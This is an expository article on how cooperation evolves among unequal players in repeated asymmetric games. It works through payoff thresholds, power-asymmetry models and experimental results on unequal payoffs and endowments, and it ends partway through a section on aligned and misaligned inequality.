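# Cooperation between players of unequal power, payoffs and information in asymmetric games

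## Repeated games and the ways in which players can be unequal

An asymmetric game is one in which the players differ in payoffs, resources, available moves or information, so that swapping them changes the game. A buyer and a seller play one, as do an employer and an employee. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a two-player game as symmetric if both players have the same moves and, if they traded places, each would earn what the other had earned, and as asymmetric otherwise.

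The theory of how cooperation evolves developed around symmetric games. It asks how costly help can persist among individuals who each do better by withholding it. One of its main answers is direct reciprocity, in which cooperation lasts because each player's future behaviour depends on how the other has behaved. Many models of reciprocity treat the players as interchangeable in what they can do and earn, as Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games*. Research on unequal players has increased only recently, and it takes its games and most of its methods from the symmetric theory.

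### Three games of cooperation

The donation game is the simplest of them. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, where b is larger than c. Defecting changes neither payoff. In each cell below, the first payoff is player 1's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
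| Player 1 defects | b, −c | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. A player facing a cooperator earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and a player facing a defector earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns c more whatever the other player does. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

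In the milder snowdrift game, which McAvoy and Hauert (2015) describe in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If both shovel, they split the cost c, and if only one shovels, that driver bears all of it. Either way, both get the benefit b of driving on. As long as b exceeds c, each driver does best by shovelling if the other doesn't and staying put if the other does.

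The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In every round, each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to contribute. The contributions are multiplied by a productivity factor r, and all n players share the result equally. Hübner and colleagues explain that r must lie between 1 and n, so that every contribution makes the group richer but returns less to the contributor than they put in. With two players and r = 1.6, a contributed coin returns 0.8 to each player, so the pair gains 0.6 while the contributor loses 0.2.

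### What repetition changes

Suppose that after every round of the donation game, the same two players meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A player who defects in one round can lose the partner's help in later rounds, so cooperation can be worthwhile.

The standard strategy for studying that chance is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah briefly mentioned it in a 1965 book on experiments with pairs of students, according to *Game theory in biology*, and it became famous when it won two computer tournaments run by Robert Axelrod. In *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) set it against constant defection. These two strategies are enough if the aim is only to test whether reciprocity can work. The table gives the expected total payoff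 to the strategy on the left over the whole encounter.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| Constant defection | b | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so each collects b − c as many times as they meet. A constant defector gets the benefit from a tit-for-tat player once, in the first round, and nothing afterwards. In a population where everyone plays tit-for-tat, a newcomer who always defects does worse than the rest if

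(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to w > c/b. The chance of meeting again must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. Robert Trivers published a similar result in 1971 and credited it to William Hamilton.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for w is one third. If w is 0.5, a pair plays two rounds on average, a tit-for-tat player among other tit-for-tat players earns 4, and a defector among them earns 3. If w falls to 0.25, the average drops to one and a third rounds, and the tit-for-tat player earns about 2.7, less than the defector, who still earns 3.

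The condition protects existing cooperation but does not get it started, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns −c while they earn 0, however large w is. From the payoffs in the table, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection only once its share of the population exceeds a tipping point of c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)). In the example, the tipping point is one half at w = 0.5 and under 6 percent at w = 0.9. Longer relationships therefore make cooperation harder to exploit and reduce the share of reciprocators needed to establish it.

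### How strategies spread and when they are stable

These arguments assume that successful strategies become more common. Evolutionary game theory leaves open how this happens. Under reproduction, players with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit their strategy. Under imitation, players compare their own payoff with that of a role model and tend to copy whoever earns more. The parameter that sets how strongly payoffs affect this process is the intensity of selection. The usual equation for large populations, the replicator equation, covers both readings:

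rate of change of a strategy's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff).

John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized the matching idea of stability in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the established strategy must earn more against itself than a newcomer earns against it. If those payoffs are equal, the established strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself.

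Tit-for-tat passes the first step against constant defection when w > c/b. It fails both steps against unconditional cooperation, because the two strategies cooperate with each other in every round and are indistinguishable. Unconditional cooperators can therefore drift into a population of reciprocators, and once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them. In this literature, "evolutionarily stable" often means stable against specific rivals, usually constant defection.

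Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, finds this drift in simulations, where cooperation typically collapses after reciprocators become too lenient. Population size matters a great deal. Populations of 100 often stayed at low payoffs in the donation game. Populations of 1,000 with frequent random changes of strategy reached the highest possible payoff in nearly every game Nowak tried, including prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games, provided players could remember the last two rounds. All of those games were symmetric, so this success may not carry over to unequal players.

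### One population or two

When players have different roles, a modeller has to decide who fills them. In a two-population model, each role has its own population, and the two populations adapt to each other. In a single-population model, any player may be given either role and so needs a strategy for both. Tuyls and colleagues compare this to chess, where a good player must know how to play both white and black.

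Unequal costs in the donation game show why the choice matters. Suppose both players give the same benefit, b = 3, but cooperation costs one role 0.5 and the other 1.5, so the average cost is still 1. In a two-population model, reciprocity must be worthwhile for each role separately, which requires w above 1/6 for the low-cost role and above 1/2 for the high-cost role. At w = 0.4, the high-cost population abandons tit-for-tat. The low-cost population then faces defectors and abandons it too, so cooperation lasts only if reciprocity is worthwhile for the role with the weaker reason to cooperate.

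In a single population, a coin toss can assign the roles before each encounter. If players use the same strategy in both roles, their costs average 1 and the old threshold of one third applies, so at w = 0.4 cooperation survives a constant defector. But the averaging depends on players ignoring their role. A newcomer who reciprocates in the low-cost role and defects in the high-cost one earns more than the rest, and cooperation breaks down much as before. Whether people notice and act on their position is therefore an important assumption in any single-population model. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, model power both as a permanent trait, with two populations, and as something that changes with circumstances, with one population. They argue that the second model is closer to human life, where most variation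 in perceived power comes from the situation.

Separate populations also change what stability means. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, point out that payoffs in one role depend only on what the other populations do. A newcomer among the buyers never trades with another buyer, so the second step of the stability definition, which compares how the two strategies fare against the newcomer, does not apply. Only strict Nash equilibria, in which any player who switches alone does worse, remain stable. Games with several stages rarely have a strict equilibrium, because strategies that differ only in situations that never arise earn the same. Theorists have proposed several rival definitions to deal with these problems, and *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) compares them. Most applied models avoid the issue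 by testing whether cooperation survives against a short list of alternative strategies.

### Differences in the player and differences in the surroundings

A player may give more because of personal ability or because of a favourable position. McAvoy and Hauert call the first kind of asymmetry genotypic and the second ecological. A skilled worker keeps the skill when changing jobs, but the advantages of a well-supplied shop pass to whoever takes it over.

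The difference between imitation and reproduction matters because a strategy can spread without the advantages of the player who used it. A weak player can copy a strong cooperator's behaviour but not its strength, whereas offspring inherit both. McAvoy and Hauert show that models based on copying and models based on inheritance, which are often mathematically identical in symmetric games, differ once players have unequal abilities. If ability is inherited, a modeller can treat each combination of ability and behaviour as one strategy in a larger symmetric game. When players only imitate, abilities stay in place and act as features of the location.

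The main theorem covers single-round games on large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. When selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence whose strategy spreads, differences between locations average out. An unequal donation game then evolves like a symmetric one with the mean benefit and the mean cost. In simulations with 500 players, the averaging held at a selection intensity of 0.01 but clearly failed at 0.5, so the theorem is a poor guide to situations where people respond strongly to what they earn.

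The game an individual player faces can also differ from the one defined by average payoffs. In one of McAvoy and Hauert's snowdrift games, the benefit is 5, and clearing the road alone costs some players about 2.6 and others about 5.4. The first group would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, but the second would rather stay stuck, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

### The inequalities in question

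Players can be unequal in at least five respects that matter for reciprocity:

- Control over the other's payoff. One player's help is worth more to the partner than the partner's help is in return. Colnaghi and colleagues find that this raises the continuation probability needed for cooperation above c/b.
- Endowment and productivity. One player has more to contribute, or each unit that player contributes produces more. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, varied both at once in an experiment with more than 1,600 participants.
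- The options to leave, replace or punish. A player who can easily find another partner, or who can impose a large penalty at little cost, has ways of responding to defection that the other lacks.
- Information and memory. One player may know the payoffs or the partner's history while the other does not, or may base decisions on more past rounds.
- Speed of adaptation. One side may revise its behaviour faster. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) represents this by multiplying each population's equation by a rate of its own.

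In practice, inequalities in power, payoffs and information tend to occur together. A large employer usually pays out more than any one worker can return, can replace the worker more easily than the worker can replace the job, and knows more about wages elsewhere. Most models let players differ in only one or two of these ways, which makes the effects easier to trace but leaves combinations largely unexplored.

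### What "strong" means

Researchers use "strong" and "powerful" for several of these advantages. McAvoy and Hauert call a cooperator strong if it gives a larger benefit or incurs a lower cost. In Bone, Wallace and colleagues' *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015), strong players have more power to punish. In *Avoiding the bullies*, dominant individuals are certain to win any conflict over a resource. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) links strategic power to extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best reply but gives the extortioner the larger share of the gains.

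A player can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. In the model of Colnaghi and colleagues, the high-power player gives the larger benefit and receives the smaller one, and so earns less from mutual cooperation. The player who earns more, whom everyday speech would call strong, is therefore the weak one in this model. Colnaghi and colleagues report that in experiments with unequal payoffs, the temptation to defect is greater for players who have less to gain from cooperating. From the same data, a reader will conclude that strong players defect more if strength means control over the other's payoff, and less if it means high earnings.

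From here on, "the stronger player" means the player whose choices have the larger effect on the other's payoff. That player may be richer or poorer than the other, and may or may not be able to punish or replace them.

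## Unequal control over the other player's payoff

A parent's help usually matters more to a small child than the child's help does to the parent. Colnaghi and colleagues add this inequality to the donation game with one number, the power asymmetry α, which ranges from 0 to just below 1. When the stronger player cooperates, the weaker player receives (1 + α)b. When the weaker player cooperates, the stronger player receives (1 − α)b. Cooperating has the same cost c for both players. In the table, the stronger player's payoff comes first.

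| | Weaker player cooperates | Weaker player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player cooperates | (1 − α)b − c, (1 + α)b − c | −c, (1 + α)b |
| Stronger player defects | (1 − α)b, −c | 0, 0 |

The benefits of mutual cooperation always add up to 2b, so a higher α changes only the split, in the weaker player's favour. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation earns the weaker player 1.1 and the stronger player 0.1.

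### The threshold for stable cooperation

In the simplest version of the model, power is permanent. Stronger and weaker players form two populations, and each population contains tit-for-tat players and constant defectors. The comparison between the two strategies is the same as for equal players, except that the stronger player receives (1 − α)b instead of b. When nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, reciprocity is the better choice for the stronger player if

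((1 − α)b − c)/(1 − w) > (1 − α)b.

This simplifies, as before, to

w > c/((1 − α)b).

The weaker player's condition, w > c/((1 + α)b), is easier to meet. As with unequal costs, cooperation depends on the player with less reason to cooperate, so w has to exceed the stronger player's threshold. Tit-for-tat works by threatening to withhold help, and the weaker player has little help to withhold from the stronger one. Forgiving some defections would weaken this threat further, so the model also limits how forgiving the weaker player can be.

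The next table gives the thresholds for b = 1 and c = 0.4.

| α | Stronger player's gain per round | Stronger player's threshold for w | Weaker player's threshold for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.5, the pair must expect to meet at least five times, compared with fewer than two when the players are equal. At α = 0.6, the stronger player's benefit from cooperation only equals its cost, so no relationship is long enough, because w is always below 1. Cooperation becomes impossible in this model once α reaches 1 − c/b, so it can survive more inequality when c is small relative to b.

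Inequality also makes cooperation harder to establish, because the stronger players need more of the weaker players to reciprocate before they gain by reciprocating themselves. The share of reciprocators among the weaker players must exceed c(1 − w)/(w((1 − α)b − c)). At w = 0.9, this threshold is about 7 percent for equal players and 44 percent at α = 0.5. The weaker players gain by reciprocating once about 4 percent of the stronger players do.

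### When power changes from one encounter to the next

In the second version of the model, everyone belongs to one population and can be strong in one encounter and weak in the next. A given player meets an equal in half of its encounters, is the stronger player in a quarter, and is the weaker player in a quarter.

If players ignored their roles, the benefits would average out to b, as unequal costs did in the earlier example, and the threshold would return to c/b. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games with Environmental Feedback* (Hauert, Saade and McAvoy, 2018) finds the same averaging in single-round games where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, as long as the quality of each player's surroundings stays fixed.

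In the model by Colnaghi and colleagues, players can tell whether a partner is equal, stronger or weaker. A strategy specifies either tit-for-tat or constant defection for each case, which makes eight strategies. In a population of reciprocators, a newcomer who defects only against weaker partners does better than the rest unless w exceeds c/((1 − α)b).

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, such a newcomer's strategy does badly once it is common. When two players who follow it meet as unequals, the weaker one cooperates once, loses c and receives nothing, and then both defect. Two other role-dependent strategies are evolutionarily stable for some values of α and w: reciprocating only with equals, and reciprocating only with unequals. But when Colnaghi and colleagues calculated how often each strategy would take over a finite population, reciprocating only with unequals never came out ahead,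 and reciprocating only with equals did so only in a narrow range of w and in populations of 500 or 1,000. In nearly all cases, the population settled on universal defection when w was low and universal reciprocity when it was high. Recognising who has more power therefore helps little in this game.

### Unequal power in the snowdrift game

The ability is more useful in the snowdrift game. In the version that Colnaghi and colleagues study, clearing the road takes effort worth 2c in total, which two cooperators split and a lone cooperator bears in full. The weaker player again gets a benefit of (1 + α)b and the stronger player (1 − α)b. With the same numbers as before and α = 0.5, clearing the road alone leaves a weaker player with 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and a stronger player with 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so only the weaker player would rather do all the work than leave it undone.

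If power is permanent, the threshold for stable reciprocity is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma. If power varies, a new strategy can spread, in which players reciprocate with equal and stronger partners but defect against weaker ones. At α = 0.5, this strategy outperformed both universal reciprocity and universal defection when w was low, but universal reciprocity overtook it as w rose. Colnaghi and colleagues explain this shift by noting that players who bear the cost in the weaker role will receive the same service when they are in the stronger one.

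The weaker player clears the road only once, though, because they follow tit-for-tat and stop after seeing the other player defect. Two players who follow this strategy collect the benefit in the first round and nothing in later ones, which helps explain why the strategy does best when encounters are short. Even with this strategy available, the overall rate of cooperation fell as α rose, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

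### How far the threshold depends on the assumptions

Colnaghi and colleagues conclude that power asymmetry undermines reciprocity. The threshold has a simple general form that can be used to check how much of this conclusion comes from the set-up. In the donation game, a player gains by reciprocating if w exceeds the player's own cost divided by the benefit received from the partner. The condition does not depend on the benefit the player gives the partner.

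Now suppose that the stronger player can give more without reducing what the weaker player can give. The stronger player gives 1.5, the weaker player still gives 1, and both pay 0.4. The stronger player's threshold is then 0.4 and the weaker player's is 0.27, so cooperation is exactly as stable as between equals. It would remain so if the stronger player gave 15 or 150. In the original model, cooperation becomes less stable because the weaker player gives less as α rises, which happens only because the total is fixed at 2b. That model fits cases in which one side's influence grows at the other's expense, but not cases in which one side simply has more to offer. In public goods games, inequality can even help. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) identifies cases in which full cooperation is feasible only if endowments are unequal.

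The assumption of equal costs matters just as much. At α = 0.5, a stronger player whose cost of cooperating is 0.2 instead of 0.4 has a threshold of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the same as between equals. Sharing information or lending a spare tool may have such a low cost. If the stronger player's cost instead rises in proportion to the benefit it provides, it gives up 0.6 to get back 0.5 and loses by cooperating, however long the relationship lasts.

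The third assumption is that only tit-for-tat and constant defection compete. Colnaghi and colleagues argue that, without mistakes, no cooperative strategy can displace defection if tit-for-tat cannot. That reasoning comes from symmetric games, where both players can reasonably cooperate equally often. Unequal players can do better by cooperating at different rates. For example, tit-for-tat always fails at α = 0.6, but another arrangement can work. The weaker player helps in every round, the stronger player helps in every second round, starting with the first, and either player stops helping for good if the other breaks the arrangement. On average, the stronger player earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 per round, and the weaker player earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The arrangement is stable for any w above about 0.64, because each player's future earnings then outweigh the gain from a single breach.

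This arrangement is stable, but it yields the pair a combined 0.6 per round, half of the 1.2 that full cooperation would yield. The players also have to find the pattern and agree on it. The threshold is best read as a limit on relationships in which both sides help every time.

### Simulations in which power raised cooperation

Simulations two decades earlier had suggested the opposite. Majeski (2004), in *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation*, modelled relations between states. Agents occupy cells on a grid, play repeatedly with their immediate neighbours and gain energy from their payoffs. They use up energy to survive each round, die if it runs out and reproduce if they collect enough. Majeski placed ten cooperative agents among fifty that always defected and recorded whether cooperation took over.

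In some runs, the cooperative agents had one of two kinds of power. One was a higher payoff whatever happened. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, they gained 2 instead of 1 from mutual cooperation and lost 2 instead of 3 when exploited. The other was the right to refuse a neighbour who had less energy and had defected in three of the last six rounds.

Both kinds of power, higher payoffs and the right to refuse, helped agents who cooperated unconditionally. Without power, such agents never displaced the defectors in the prisoner's dilemma. They succeeded in two runs out of ten with higher payoffs and in seven with the right to refuse, although cooperation later collapsed at least once in most of these runs. Tit-for-tat players succeeded in every run of the prisoner's dilemma even without power, so power could not improve their result. In Chicken, another name for the snowdrift game, they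 took over without power, but cooperation always collapsed later. Higher payoffs did not prevent the collapse, while the right to refuse prevented it in all ten runs.

Majeski disagrees with Colnaghi and colleagues mostly about what power means. In Colnaghi and colleagues' model, the stronger player has more effect on the partner and gets less in return, which weakens the reason to cooperate. The higher payoffs in Majeski's simulations don't affect the partner. They subsidize cooperators, keeping them alive while they are being exploited. Majeski also gave power only to cooperative agents, so the results show that cooperation spreads when cooperators are richer or choosier than defectors, but not what would happen if defectors had the same advantages. The right to refuse had the larger effect, and it is a form of partner choice that works differently from control over payoffs.

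### Experiments with unequal payoffs

The threshold model's central claim is that cooperation depends on the player who gains least from it. Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* by having 770 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a die roll decided whether there would be another round. A lone defector earned 10 points and the exploited partner 0, and two defectors earned 3 each. Mutual cooperation paid both players 9 in one condition, both players 6 in another, and one player 9 and the other 6 in the unequal condition. Cooperation becomes worthwhile at w = 0.14 for a player who earns 9 from it and at w = 0.57 for a player who earns 6.

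At w = 0.8, players cooperated in 70 percent of first-round choices when both stood to earn 9, 34 percent when both stood to earn 6, and 32 percent in the unequal condition. A weaker incentive for one player thus lowered cooperation about as much as a weaker incentive for both, and the inequality itself seems to have had no further effect. Participants whose choices in a separate bargaining game showed a dislike of earning less than others cooperated about as often as everyone else. When the two players swapped roles every round, which evened out their earnings over time, cooperation rose to 50 percent.

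Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that cooperation dropped when the players had unequal payoffs, which the model does not predict. At the University of Bonn, 54 students each played 40 rounds with the same partner, knowing the payoffs and the number of rounds. In one symmetric game, mutual cooperation gave each player 12, mutual defection gave each 6, and a lone defector got 18 while the partner got nothing. In a second symmetric game, every payoff was two thirds as large. The unequal game gave one player the high payoffs and the other the low ones. Students cooperated 59 percent of the time in the high-payoff game, 70 percent in the low-payoff game and 39 percent in the unequal game.

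Scaling all of one player's payoffs up or down does not change that player's incentives. For both players in the unequal game, the cost of cooperating was half the benefit received from the partner, as in the symmetric games. If only incentives mattered, cooperation should not have fallen.

A likely explanation is that players compare their earnings with their partner's. In a 1974 study that Beckenkamp and colleagues review, Talley also tripled one player's payoffs and varied whether players knew what the other could earn. Full information raised cooperation when the payoffs were equal and lowered it when they were unequal. Bland and colleagues found no such effect with 110 people in each condition. Beckenkamp and colleagues had only 18 in each, and cooperation in their unequal game differed significantly only from that in the low-paying symmetric game. The evidence that weak incentives reduce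 cooperation is therefore stronger than the evidence that people withhold it out of resentment.

#### Who defects, who restarts and who retaliates

In the Bonn experiment, the low-paid player had more control over the other player's payoff, since cooperating gave the partner 12, while the partner's cooperation gave only 8 in return. Low-paid players were more likely to end a spell of cooperation. Of the 78 times that both players cooperated and had another round to play, the low-paid player defected next in nine cases and the high-paid player in two. High-paid players more often tried to restart cooperation after mutual defection, doing so in 28 of 155 cases compared with 11 for low-paid players, although this difference was not statistically significant across the nine pairs. Sheposh and Gallo found a similar gap in 1973, with low-paid players cooperating 25 percent of the time and high-paid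 players 37 percent.

The evidence on retaliation is less clear than later summaries suggest. In the Bonn experiment's round-by-round counts, high-paid players who had just cooperated and been exploited defected in the next round in 51 of 65 cases (78 percent), compared with 33 of 53 (62 percent) for low-paid players. Both figures include one pair that took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds, but the high-paid players' rate would still be higher without it. Colnaghi and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as showing that high-paid players are less likely to answer a defection with a defection. High-paid players seem to have been more willing to end a long deadlock, but not more willing to overlook a new defection.

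Few pairs found a way to compensate the low-paid player. Both players would have averaged 9 points if the high-paid player had always cooperated and the low-paid player had defected in every fourth round, but no pair settled on this pattern. The pair that took turns averaged 9 and 6, less than the 12 and 8 they would have earned by always cooperating. In earlier experiments by Murnighan and colleagues, players who could exchange messages found complex patterns of this kind, which were stable once established. Unequal arrangements like the one that keeps cooperation from failing at α = 0.6 may therefore depend on whether the players can communicate.

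#### The order of moves

In games played only once, nobody can compensate a partner later, and unequal gains seem to matter more. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players who stood to earn 4 from mutual cooperation cooperated less if their partner would earn 6 than if both would earn 4. The partners who stood to earn 6 cooperated about as often as players in the equal game (36 percent against 35 percent). They cooperated more than players in the equal game when they moved second and had seen the other player cooperate.

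The order of moves can offset some of the inequality. *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2007) compared games in which both players chose at once with games in which one chose first. Unequal payoffs reduced cooperation in the simultaneous games. In the sequential games, cooperation was highest when the disadvantaged player went first. A disadvantaged player who moves first cannot exploit a partner who has already cooperated, and the player with more to gain from cooperation decides last.

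## Unequal endowments and unequal productivity

A player's help can be worth more because the player has more to give or because each unit given does more good. The donation game combines both in a single benefit, b, while the linear public goods game represents them separately. Each player i now has their own endowment eᵢ and productivity rᵢ, with rᵢ still between 1 and n. All n players still split the multiplied contributions equally.

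Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues worked out in 2019 which endowments best support cooperation in pairs. Hübner, Staab and colleagues answered the same question for groups of any size in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (2024).

### What full cooperation requires

Full cooperation means that every player contributes the whole endowment in every round. A coin from player i returns rᵢ/n coins to its owner, so contributing everything costs the player (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ per round. In return, the player gets a share of what the others' contributions produce, which is the sum of their rⱼeⱼ divided by n. Suppose that the others stop contributing for good after a single lapse. As in the donation game, the player then gains by carrying on if w is at least the cost divided by the benefit:

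w ≥ (n − rᵢ)eᵢ / (sum of rⱼeⱼ over all other players j).

Hübner and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium exactly when no player has to give up more than w times what they receive from the others. The result holds for strategies with any length of memory, because no response deters a defector more than a permanent end to contributions.

A player with a large endowment has more to give up, and a player with low productivity gets less back from each coin contributed. In *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks*, Li, Wu and Su (2025) derive a threshold for cooperation that reflects both effects when people belong to several groups at once. They conclude that the first person to stop contributing will probably be rich, unproductive and active in few groups. Equal endowments can therefore make full cooperation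 harder if some people belong to more groups than others.

In this example, two players have productivities of 1.8 and 1.2, and a total endowment of 1 is divided between them. The more productive player loses 0.1 for each coin it contributes, because it gets back half of the 1.8 coins created. The less productive player loses 0.4. The table gives each player's threshold for different divisions of the endowment. A threshold above 1 means that no relationship is long enough to sustain cooperation.

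| Share held by the more productive player | More productive player's threshold for w | Less productive player's threshold for w | Total payoff if both contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.06 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.50 |
| 62% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.57 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.74 |

With equal endowments, full cooperation requires a w of about 0.44, the threshold for the less productive player. Moving endowment to the more productive player lowers this threshold because the less productive player then has less to give up and receives more. When the more productive player holds about 62 percent of the total endowment, both players have a threshold of 0.27. Above that share, the more productive player has the higher threshold. Above 86 percent, full cooperation is impossible because that player's half of the pool is worth less than the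 endowment they put in.

With 62 percent of the endowment, the more productive player is also much stronger. Their contribution gives the partner 0.56 per round, and they receive only 0.23 from the partner's. In the model of Colnaghi and colleagues, a gap this large would raise the required w by about 70 percent. It does not raise it here, because the stronger player loses only 0.06 by contributing, while the weaker player loses 0.15.

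### The most resilient division and the most efficient one

Hübner and colleagues distinguish two aims in dividing the endowment. The most resilient division sustains full cooperation at the lowest possible w. The most efficient division yields the highest total payoff that the players can sustain at a given w. For two players, the resilient division is the one that makes both thresholds equal:

e₁/e₂ = √(r₂(2 − r₂)) / √(r₁(2 − r₁)).

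The efficient division gives the more productive player, here player 1, as much as possible without making it worthwhile for them to stop contributing. With a total endowment of 1, their share is

e₁ = wr₂/(2 − r₁ + wr₂).

In the example, this comes to 75 percent at w = 0.5 and 84 percent at w = 0.9. The total payoff rises from 1.57 under the resilient division to 1.65 and 1.71, respectively. But under the efficient division, the more productive player does better by defecting if w falls even slightly.

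Efficiency and resilience both favour giving more to more productive players, but efficiency calls for more inequality unless all players are equally productive or w is so low that only one division works. The resilient division gives every player something, whereas the efficient one may leave the least productive player with nothing.

The inequality of the resilient division depends on productivity relative to group size. For three players with productivities of 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1, the division is nearly equal, at 35, 33 and 32 percent, and requires a w of 0.62. If each productivity is about 1.4 higher, the most productive player gets back nearly all of each coin they contribute. That player then receives 93 percent, and the required w falls to 0.005. Adding an identical copy of each player makes the shares nearly equal again, with a required w of 0.24. Unequal endowments therefore add little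 stability in large groups of moderately productive people.

The main three-player example has productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1. The table compares four ways of dividing the endowment, with shares in order of productivity.

| Division | Shares | Lowest w for full cooperation | Total payoff under full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.45 | 1.77 |
| Most resilient | 51%, 26%, 23% | 0.24 | 2.03 |
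| Most efficient at w = 0.3 | 59%, 33%, 8% | 0.30 | 2.17 |
| Best in learning simulations | 65%, 35%, 0% | 0.37 | 2.28 |

#### What simulated players learn

The first three rows assume that the players have already reached full cooperation. To test whether players would get there, Hübner and colleagues simulated players who revise their strategies. From time to time, a player compares their payoff with what a randomly drawn alternative strategy would have earned, and the better the alternative, the more likely the player is to switch. Because players don't copy one another, the method is suitable for players in unequal positions. The players contribute everything or nothing, respond only to the previous round and sometimes make mistakes.

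In the three-player example, the group earned most when the least productive player received nothing, but this was still only 1.73, well short of the 2.28 that full cooperation would have yielded. In a two-player game with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the best share for the more productive player was 79 percent. This lies between the resilient share of 69 percent and the 93 percent that would be most efficient in a game that never ends. Staying close to the resilient division was generally more beneficial in noisier settings.

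Hübner and colleagues say that the 2019 experiment by Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues fits this pattern. Two of its divisions were close to those that produced the most cooperation and the highest payoffs in the simulations. Participants cooperated about 73 percent of the time under both, and earned more under the one closer to the division with the highest payoffs.

#### Partial contributions

Groups can do well without full cooperation. Suppose the more productive player in the first example has only 25 percent of the endowment. Full cooperation is then impossible, but at w = 0.9 it is still worthwhile for the richer player to contribute about two thirds of their coins while the poorer one contributes everything. The pair earns 1.30, compared with 1.50 under equal endowments and 1 if nobody contributes.

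Players can gain slightly more when their contributions change over time. Hübner and colleagues (2025) study a pair with productivities of 1.5 and 1.1 at w = 0.9. If both players contribute the same amounts in every round, the pair gains at most 0.366 for each coin contributed. If the more productive player contributes alone in the first round, the gain rises to 0.375. That player can accept the worse start because later gains are just large enough to make up for it. Varying contributions over time never helps when all players are equally productive.

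### Experiments with unequal endowments

When everyone is equally productive, the condition favours equal endowments, and the richest player is the first to gain by stopping. Experiments show a similar pattern. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) pooled data from 24 linear public goods experiments with 7,650 participants in groups of three to five. Groups with equal endowments contributed 58.6 percent of their coins, compared with 45.6 percent for groups with unequal endowments.

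The shortfall came mainly from the rich, whom Suchon and Théroude define as players with more than their group's median endowment. The rich contributed 43 percent of their endowment, while the poor contributed 55 percent, which was not significantly less than in equal groups. Between mildly and highly unequal groups, the estimated contribution of the rich fell from 53 to 31 percent, while that of the poor fell only from 56 to 51 percent.

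This widening was absent in the first round, so it probably develops as players respond to one another. Suchon and Théroude suggest that people try to match the share that others contribute, but that a given share costs a rich player more coins. In about 96 percent of their observations, all group members got the same return from the public good. The data therefore show what happens when only endowments differ, and provide little evidence about groups in which the rich are also more productive.

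### Aligned and misaligned inequality

Wang and colleagues varied endowments and productivity together. They call inequality aligned if the more productive player has the larger endowment, and misaligned if that player has the smaller one. The experiment had 16 treatments and 1,692 participants. Ten treatments used pairs, with five combinations of endowments and productivities under each of two reward rules. The other six used groups of four. In the two-player treatments, students at Beijing Normal University played one session in each role, with a new partner for the second. Each session had at least 20 rounds, and both players knew all endowments and productivities.

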